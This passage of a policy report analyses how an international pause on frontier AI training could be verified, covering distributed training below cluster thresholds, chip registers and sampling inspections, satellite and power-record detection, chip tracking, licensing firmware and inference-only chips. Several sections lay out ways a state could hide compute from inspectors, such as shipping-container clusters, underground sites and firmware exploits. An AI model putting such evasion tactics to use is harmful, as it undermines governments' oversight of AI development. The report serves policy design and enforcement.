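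Limited memory at small sites adds a further penalty. Each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the model must be small, and an evader with a lot of computation has to train it on far more text than is efficient. The last column below gives the size of a well-planned run in a single data centre that would produce a model of the same quality.

| Training achieved after losses from distribution (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent well-planned run (FLOP) |
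|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold and match current frontier models. The simulations support the claim about thresholds up to 10^26 FLOP, but they did not cover the two proposals at 10^27. The claim about matching frontier models looks too strong. Even the $3.8 billion network produces only the equivalent of a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the estimated size of GPT-4's training run. Better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable than GPT-4 was, but a frontier run in late 2026 would use nearly a hundred times as much computation.

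The top of the range is also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with no more than 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then had to extrapolate to up to 250 times as many copies. The model also assumes that the evader never runs out of fresh text. However, Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had originally assumed. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP depends much less on extrapolation, since somebody has already done a run half that size.

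In many of these cases, the evader does best with chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips fall just below the capacity threshold but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, over three times as much as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues considered memory and judged it less important than speed. That may be right for an ordinary data centre, but an evader with scattered sites is often limited by memory before speed.

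MIRI has since amended its definition. A cluster is now covered if it exceeds either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. An evader using those A100s could keep only 16 of them at an unregistered site instead of 50, which reduces the largest model the site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The evader could still split a larger model between sites, but this would mean sending more data and losing more efficiency.

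MIRI says that the change forces an evader to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's full study, published a month later, estimates a smaller cost increase of about 50 per cent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. On that estimate, a $31 million project would cost about $46 million, which a government could easily afford. The extra sites matter more, because the evader has to buy equipment for all of them and find people to install and maintain it. If the fivefold increase applies to a run of this size, the evader would need about 170 sites instead of 34. Rahman rates the memory limit as moderately effective against both states and private groups, and thinks it works best by giving investigators more to find.

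The amended definition does not cover the smallest breach, shown in the first row of the table, because each of the two sites has 16 H100s with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity threshold may have to be lowered, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. The same evader would then need about four sites instead of two. No plausible definition of a cluster will be enough to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP unless the authorities also know where nearly all the chips are.

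If drafters instead tightened the bandwidth condition enough to catch DiLoCo traffic, it would also catch ordinary broadband. They chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no home connection is that fast, but DiLoCo can run on less than a two-hundredth of that. The memory limit causes much less trouble for honest owners. Workstations with four to eight chips stay below it, as do standard eight-chip H100 servers, which have 640 gigabytes.

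Some critics think this approach cannot work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. His argument overstates the problem for now, since even the scattered training runs in Rahman's simulations use specialised chips that a government can register. The objection would become serious if people could train capable models on devices they already own.

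### Phones and home computers

Epoch AI describes one step in that direction, which is to divide a model's weights among many machines so that each holds only a small part and devices with little memory can join. A limit on memory at each site would not stop this, although such a network has to send far more data than one in which every site has a full copy.

*AI 2040: Plan A* leaves consumer devices unregulated at first because using them to evade the ban would be too hard to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which even the Chinese government could not do in secret.

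Plan A's conclusion that consumer devices are safe to ignore depends on where the limit is. If a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the number of devices needed falls in proportion to the compute, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the world's phones and computers. This estimate is rough, and nobody has trained a model of that size on phones, but a pause with a strict limit cannot assume that the conclusion still holds.

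The planners expect the exemption to need review. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s, they would either cap it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. Astral Codex Ten says nobody would need a licence for a laptop, though under a cap the buyer might have to pay a tax on it.

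## Finding and counting the chips that already exist

Millions of AI chips would already be running when a pause began, and Scher and Thiergart knew of nobody who had kept central track of them. Their procedure for finding the chips needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count a sample, and cameras are then used to check that the chips aren't moved. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips.

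### Chips before buildings

Scher and Thiergart would look for both chips and data centres, but would rely mainly on tracking chips. Data centres may be easier to find because they are much bigger and stay in one place, but a state could hide them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. By the estimate Scher and Thiergart use, about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a cheat might not need to build a new one. A government could also power the chips without using the public grid. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

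Most data centres have nothing to do with AI. In 2024 other work used more than 80 per cent of their electricity. Inspectors who visited every large data centre would spend most of their time at sites that do no AI work, and would sometimes need to enter buildings that house classified government networks. The agreement restricts chips, which come from a few factories whose owners know how many they made. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered.

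One of their arguments is weaker for chips that already exist. Each year's new chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the previous year's, so after five years a cluster of the same capacity would need about a tenth as much power. But a cheater benefits from this only by obtaining the newer chips, because chips hidden on the first day keep drawing as much power as before.

### Declarations and sales records

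The procedure starts with a register. Chip owners and data-centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and they update the entry whenever they sell one. Inspectors then compare the register with the manufacturers' figures:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips confirmed in place − chips confirmed destroyed.

Small errors in this subtraction matter a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. A 1 per cent error in that total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000.

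Sales records also go out of date. American exporters already report quantities and end users to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that these filings show the total shipped to date, not what is on a site now. The buyer may have resold or scrapped the chips since the sale. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, adds that exporters must trace their customers down the supply chain, but enforcement is still patchy for the resellers and distributors in between.

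A manufacturer's records may list smuggled chips under a buyer in another country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. To make an honest declaration, Beijing would have to admit that Chinese companies held smuggled chips, so a treaty would probably need an amnesty for past smuggling.

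### Counting, sealing and moving the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out how an inspection might go. The company sends its documents to the agency or to an accredited auditor in advance. On site, the auditor reads the serial numbers on the chips, checks them against the company's inventory and the numbers it reported, and takes photographs that record the time and place. The inspection report lists the chips seen, any discrepancies, and the company's explanations or proposed corrections. The procedure is meant for export controls, but treaty inspectors could follow the same steps.

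They would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. If an inspector draws 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

Inspectors who pick chips from the register and look for them in the racks can detect that an owner has moved declared chips elsewhere. They can't find undeclared chips this way, because those chips' numbers aren't in the register. To find those, they have to pick chips from the racks and look up their numbers in the register, and even then they learn only about the building they are inspecting.

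An owner could also move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors and have them counted twice. Checking serial numbers and inspecting several sites on the same day make this harder. If visits are too infrequent to catch such moves, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras pointed at the chips, controls at the site's perimeter, and seals that show whether anyone has opened the equipment. Nuclear arms treaties have used similar monitoring. Seals and cameras do not physically stop anyone from removing a chip, so they are useful only if somebody reacts when a seal is broken or a camera goes dark.

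Chips are easier to count when they are at fewer sites. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would give countries 120 days to bring every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and would require 14 days' notice of later transfers. Large data centres could themselves become declared facilities, so mostly the smaller groups of chips would have to move. Their owners would still own them and would use them over a network, as cloud customers do now. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and credit only this one with consolidating chips, although Scher and Thiergart had also suggested it. Chips are easier to lose in transit than in a data centre, so inspectors would need to match serial numbers at both ends of the journey.

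### The search for what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten define success for each of their three tasks. Monitoring succeeds when no monitored facility breaks the agreement. Chip tracking succeeds when every new chip that could contribute to a breach goes into a monitored facility. The search for hidden chips succeeds only when inspectors have found every existing group of chips above the threshold.

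For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an enforcement breaking point, the cluster size below which the available methods stop working. They find none for monitored facilities or for tracking new chips, because both controls apply chip by chip. Costs rise as the threshold falls, but as a last resort governments could shut down a monitored building or halt chip production. Neither measure helps against a hidden cluster, and smaller clusters are harder to distinguish from their surroundings. Even so, they do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, since progress there may be harder.

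Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

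The bound is less reassuring because inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15 per cent of the chips, or 3 million. Epoch's researchers work from satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. They looked only for large sites, and a government with access to company accounts and informants would find more. But if the owner is a company that takes orders from the government under inspection, inspectors can ask it where the chips are and may not get a truthful answer, so a state could build a hidden cluster from chips whose owners are known.

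### Satellites, aircraft and electricity records

Satellite images are good for checking claims about sites analysts already know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier shows that the foundations were unfinished.

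Satellite images are a much less precise guide to what is inside a data centre. Epoch AI counted the cooling units at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and estimated a power capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure is 300. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that range spans 300,000 chips, so satellite images cannot replace a count even at one of the best-known AI sites in the world.

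The Federation of American Scientists considers the images poorly suited to finding unknown sites. Its study dealt mainly with data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and with images that anyone can obtain. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. The table gives their ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records |
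|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | work | work | work |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | work | work | work partly |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | fail | work partly | work partly |
| 100 | about 100 kW | fail | fail | fail |

The change around 10 megawatts comes from cooling. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines to remove it. This equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small stands out.

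An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can cool them with air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes on the roof or beside the building that are also used at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container and can't be recognised from outside, because the container is cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

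Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. The Federation of American Scientists describes how a chartered aeroplane photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in April 2025, when xAI's permits covered only 15. But aircraft can photograph only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them, while satellites can pass overhead without permission.

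Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The records can narrow the search for a 10-megawatt AI cluster to a fairly small number of heavy, steady users, but a 100-kilowatt cluster is one of millions of ordinary customers. Inspectors also need the utility to supply the records, which a cheating state could withhold or falsify.

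### Hiding on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten rate all three methods much lower when the owner is trying to hide the cluster. The methods then work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and fail at 10,000. An owner can put a cluster inside a building that would be expected to give off heat, or underground with its own generators. They think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot rule it out, and they say the whole range is very uncertain.

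Their 10-megawatt figure also rests on little evidence, as they acknowledge. It comes from a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test did not cover sizes between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, including the 6-megawatt clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than this, but an agency that searched a whole country would also have to deal with every ordinary building that the software wrongly flagged.

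The usual answer to weak detection methods is to combine them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that one slice covers the holes in another. If two independent methods each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a site, together they have a 75 per cent chance. But a cheater can choose a hiding place that defeats both. Satellites can't see a bunker with a private generator, and the utility has no record of it, so adding electricity records to satellite images would help an inspector very little. Sales records would be more useful, because the manufacturer's files still list a chip's serial number after the chip is buried.

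### Challenge inspections

When evidence points to an undeclared site, inspectors have to visit it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places that the other side considers suspicious. There are too many possible sites for inspectors to search at random. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, described as a probable undercount, is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. At 20 visits a year, inspecting them all would take 17 to 66 years, and that excludes other possible sites such as smelters and military bases.

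Inspectors therefore need leads, such as missing serial numbers, an odd cooling tower or a tip from a whistleblower. If they suspect an underground site, they can place sensors nearby to detect the vibration of fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search. The owner may also be able to damp the vibration.

The number of inspections that each side must accept would be hard to negotiate. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and foreign policy, recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, in which the two sides proposed different numbers of inspections. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, rather than seismology. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.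 Negotiators on AI could settle their differences in the same way by exempting military sites, but a government that wanted to cheat could then hide its chips there.

For catching small clusters, a short wait before inspectors get access is more useful than a large quota of visits, because a cluster in a shipping container can leave on a lorry while the host government is still checking the inspectors' papers. The owner of a building with 100 megawatts of cooling equipment cannot move it, but might have time to remove the chips.

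### What a hidden cluster could train

Whether a missed site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days. The next table gives the times for other site sizes and limits. Its last column is for a run roughly the size of a frontier training run in late 2026.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
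|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 7.6 months | 63 years | 127 years |
| 100 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 630 years | 1,270 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do that much training in nine days, and one of 1,000 in three months. A cluster of 100,000 could match the largest runs of late 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in under four months.

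Satellites could help inspectors enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a cluster of 1,000 chips, though too small to detect by satellite, would need decades to exceed it. The same cluster could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month, so inspectors would have to rely on the register and the sales records.

The long times in the table also assume that algorithms don't improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, the owner of 10,000 hidden chips could match a late-2026 frontier model soonest by waiting nearly two and a half years and then training for about eleven months. This would take a little over three years in total, instead of thirteen. It would take longer if the pause slowed research.

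### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much computing capacity a state could conceal in total. Its estimate for *Plan A* assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The team is 80 per cent confident that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5 per cent in *Introducing Plan A* is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range. The team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they are still very unsure.

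If the range held for today's 20.2 million chips, between 20,000 and 280,000 would be hidden. The planners' median is much larger, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because their deal comes in 2029. The world would need more than 100 million H100-equivalents by then for 1.5 million to fall within the range. The median is of the same order as the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for and the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China. The three figures agree partly by coincidence, since the first is a forecast for 2029, the second is a gap in today's ownership records, and the third is an estimate of past smuggling.

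Hiding a small percentage of chips is more worrying under a pause than under Plan A, where a growing stock of monitored chips is meant to give legal projects far more computing power than a secret one. If an agreement freezes training at the level of late 2026, the risk depends on how much computing the hidden chips can do, whatever their share of the total. At half speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would complete a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a month.

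That median does not yet account for the chance that somebody discovers the project. In groups of 10,000, the chips would occupy 150 sites, each with its own builders, technicians and deliveries. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that all 150 stayed secret would be 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent. A state that hid only 10,000 chips, at a single site, would have a 98 per cent chance of keeping them secret for the year.

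## Tracking new chips and building limits into them

The search for hidden chips must continue as long as new ones keep disappearing. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 study of how governments could lose their power to restrain AI, finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them.

### Where to count

Only one or a few companies can carry out several of the stages in making an AI chip. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that produce it. One machine travels in 20 lorries and three cargo planes, according to an op-ed in Mint, so it would be hard to smuggle. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC also dominates the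 packaging that joins the logic to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Inspectors can compare the records of these companies. An H100 has five stacks of memory. Suppose the memory makers delivered 5 million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips. Half a million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some would be in defective chips, so inspectors would have to count the rejects too. Otherwise, a cheat could write off good chips as scrap.

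The weakness of this scheme is that a count at TSMC would miss the AI chips that Chinese factories already make with older lithography machines. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Under a US-China pause, foreign inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories, and Beijing would presumably want its own inspectors at TSMC. The terms of the visits to TSMC would be a diplomatic problem because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory.

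### From the factory to a registered site

Koopmanschap and Barten would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. If a chip left one stage and never reached the next, inspectors would know which chip was missing and who had it last. Their plan would by default forbid transferring chips or chip-making machines to places outside the system. A factory would have to stop production if inspectors could not track its output. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track production, but only three would send inspectors into the factories.

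Halting chip factories is a reliable last resort because there are so few of them. It would be expensive, though, since the most advanced ones also make processors for phones and personal computers. Inspectors would need to confirm that wafers ordered for phones did not become AI chips.

Chip-by-chip tracking still works with a lower compute threshold, but small thefts become more useful. A cheat who needs 32 chips instead of 32,000 can steal them from one delivery rather than many. Factory controls are weakened more, because as algorithms improve, less advanced chips become good enough for a violation, and a secret factory that could make them becomes easier to build. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the cluster it would supply. That would no longer hold if somebody invented a way to make AI chips without huge factories, which *The Closing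 Window* calls speculative.

### States outside the agreement

MIRI's proposed coalition would need to include the countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, and those that already own many AI chips. A country outside the coalition could still undermine the pause with few chips of its own. It could rent computing power in a member country, host research that a member wanted to hide, or hire some of the few people who know how to build frontier models. Its engineers could keep improving chips and algorithms. Its companies, without compliance costs, could undercut competitors inside the coalition, who would then lobby against membership.

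MIRI's main response to countries outside the coalition is to deny them chips and the machines that make them. If they rented chips inside the coalition, inspectors could catch their training runs in the same way as local ones. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from helping banned projects anywhere. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for permitted applications, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services. If one made credible progress towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters.

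MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a country that pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea's example is discouraging because it built nuclear weapons and kept them despite crippling sanctions, and MIRI believes a single reckless superintelligence project could undo everyone else's restraint. A better reason for hope is that chips are harder to make than bombs. North Korea could produce its own plutonium, but no country can yet make a state-of-the-art AI chip alone.

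MIRI also expects an outsider's chips to wear out and become obsolete. The chips would keep wearing out during any pause, but they would become obsolete more slowly if the coalition stopped making better training chips.

### Limits inside the chip

Tracking records show where a chip was delivered but not what happened to it afterwards. Engineers have proposed several controls that would work from inside the chip or right beside it.

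A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than about 300,000 kilometres per second, so

greatest possible distance = 300,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2.

A chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 750 kilometres away from it. If somebody moved the chip about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore to Shanghai, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Checks from several servers narrow down its position.

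The reply proves only that the key is near the server. Someone who extracted the key could leave it in another computer at the declared site and take the chip away, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. The method is also too coarse to distinguish two buildings in the same city. It suits export controls, which aim to stop chips from crossing borders, better than a pause, which a government might break with chips that never left the country. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought location checks would require new chips, or a second processor attached to each old one, and probably better protection against tampering in either case.

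Expiring licences would make a stolen chip less useful. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would stop or slow the chip unless it had a valid licence. A regulator would sign each licence for a fixed time or number of operations. This is called offline licensing because the owner could load the licence from a file without connecting the chip to a network. On a one-month licence, an H100 at half speed could do about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A thief would need nearly 800 newly licensed chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in that time, or about 1.5 million for a run of 2 × 10^27.

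A working chip would therefore be evidence of a recent licence, and regulators could require an inspection before each renewal. The licence would not show whether the chip was training. Someone might cheat by exploiting a flaw in the firmware, reinstalling an older version that does not check for a licence, or stealing the regulator's signing key. Because much of the system is software, it could probably be added to existing chips sooner than new hardware could be introduced, but an owner hiding chips would not install the update.

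Somebody also has to sign the licences, and better security in the chip would not settle who should. If both Washington and Beijing had to approve every renewal, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. If one signature were enough, a cheating government could renew its own licences.

A secure add-on processor could check much more. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put such a processor beside the AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with. It could also be programmed to compare the memory with the work the owner had declared and report only whether they matched, so that foreign inspectors learned nothing else.

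An attacker would try to open the enclosure without triggering it or look for a flaw in the processor. The manufacturer could also leave a secret way in, so both governments would want to examine the design and take samples apart. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some experts doubt such hardware is possible at all. In 2026, Fithian told Nautilus that verification tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid.

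### The hardwired pause

Location checks, licences and add-on processors all leave the chip itself able to train AI. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposed ending production of such chips. They included Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen. Fithian and Holliday explained the plan in the Nautilus interview, and all three wrote the op-ed in Mint. The Spanish version, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, calls the plan a hardwired pause.

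Governments would first halt production of training-capable chips, using controls on chip sales, lithography machines and rare earths. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which would run approved models quickly but be impractical for training new frontier models. Data centre owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. People could keep using AI, and international bodies might run a few "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too.

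The stock of chips that can train AI may keep growing under an ordinary pause, but with these limits it would shrink. A government that abandoned the agreement after several years would then have to rebuild much of its hardware before it could compete in AI training.

### What would make a chip unable to train

Holliday says an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training requires. This is difficult because training consists mostly of the same multiplications as inference. For each fragment of text, a chip used for training does the same calculation as in inference, then roughly twice as much calculation to work out how the weights should change. Scher and Thiergart warn that people could repurpose some existing inference chips for training.

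Designers could leave out most of the chip's arithmetic units. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps these units busy. It then writes the answer one fragment at a time, and the chip spends most of this phase waiting for data from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that graphics processing units, the family of chips that includes the H100, use less than 10% of their arithmetic capacity in this phase.

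A chip with a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic speed and the same memory could therefore generate answers about as quickly, but would take 20 times as long to train a model. Running at half their peak speed, 100,000 of these chips would need 25 years for a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but 10,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 46 days. The same chip could therefore count as inference-only if a pause set its limit at the frontier, but be a serious loophole if the limit were as low as MIRI's.

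Reading prompts would still require a chip that can do a lot of arithmetic. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes new systems from Nvidia, and from AMD and Cerebras, that pair a memory-focused chip for writing answers with powerful graphics processors for reading prompts. If the industry kept designing systems this way, data centres would still have many chips that could be used for training.

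A more drastic solution is to build the weights into the chip's wiring. Nobody could train a new model on such a chip, because the weights are fixed in the metal. The company Taalas has built one, the HC1. According to AI Central, Taalas changes only two of about 100 metal layers to make a chip for a different model, and says it can ship cards about two months after receiving the weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a similar design from Chinese research institutes and the chip company Cambricon. These chips are hard to sell while better models keep appearing. A pause would remove that disadvantage, though Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists.

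Holliday also suggests a more flexible chip that would load its weights from memory but run only models that a regulator had approved. It would depend on firmware and secret keys, so it would have the same security problems as offline licensing. Any of these designs would also need inspectors in the factories, because the machines that make inference-only chips could go back to making chips that can train models.

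### Could it last a decade?

Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last ten years or more because cheating on the necessary scale would be so hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A cheater trying to go well beyond that model would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world it was using them for something else. Fithian also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

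The op-ed acknowledges that the length of the pause would depend on how fast training becomes more efficient. The table shows how long 10,000 hidden H100s running at half speed would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 2 × 10^27 FLOP today. One column uses the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, and the other uses Rahman's assumption that a pause slows the gain to 50 per cent a year.

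| Years into the pause | Threefold gain each year | 50 per cent gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 years | 13 years |
| 5 | 19 days | 20 months |
| 10 | 2 hours | 80 days |

Ten more years of threefold gains is an extreme assumption, since researchers would lose most of the chips they use for experiments. Even at the slower rate, though, by the end of the decade a single hidden site could train a model that matches the late-2026 frontier in under three months. The authors are mainly worried about models significantly beyond that frontier. A model that needs ten times as much computation would take the same site more than two years. Their estimate of a decade is therefore plausible if research slows sharply and governments can tolerate a rival secretly catching up with the 2026 frontier, but it looks optimistic otherwise.

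Inference could also weaken the pause. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons for longer or samples many answers. A hardwired pause would put many chips into use that can run this extra inference cheaply. Existing models could also help researchers look for better training algorithms, which would move progress towards the faster column of the table.

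### The old chips and the transition

For its first few years, a hardwired pause would work like an ordinary one, because millions of chips that can train models would still be running. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimated that they would take one to four years to develop. If governments stopped production of other chips immediately, cloud companies might wait years for new hardware, but allowing production until the replacements were ready would leave governments with many more chips to retire.

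Fithian accepts that governments would need a separate plan for existing chips. They would have to register the vast majority and verify that those chips were not being used for training. He is fairly confident about the register, because businesses that buy expensive equipment report it to tax authorities to claim deductions. That argument is good for American companies but much weaker for a government hiding its own purchases.

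Retiring the chips creates another opportunity to cheat. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed, or a chip recorded as scrapped could end up in a secret data centre. If Fithian's estimate is right, 1 per cent of today's AI chips would be more than enough to repeat Astra's training run. The op-ed concedes that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

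### Reinforcement learning on legal chips

Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, so a cheat could try to do that part on legal inference-only chips. If the model's attempts at its tasks made up 90 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run, the cheat would need hidden training-capable chips for only the remaining 10^24 FLOP. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training.

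The type of inference-only chip matters a great deal because, after each adjustment, the next attempts should come from the adjusted model. A chip with fixed weights could not run that model, and a chip restricted to approved models would block it. But the HC1 accepts adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tune the model, so a cheat could put all the learning into an adapter. Regulators could require approval for adapters or ban them, but a ban would make it harder to correct a fault in a model whose weights are fixed in metal.

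A cheat could also run an approved model on thousands of tasks, keep the successful answers and use them to train a different model on hidden chips. A limit built into the legal chips would not prevent this, because those chips would only be running an approved model, which the agreement allows.

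## Limiting connections so that chips can run models but not train them

Inference-only chips would take years to design and install. In the meantime, governments could restrict the cables between existing chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, while a small group of chips can answer users' questions without exchanging data with other groups. If a data centre could move only a little data between its groups of chips, it could keep serving customers but would train large models very slowly.

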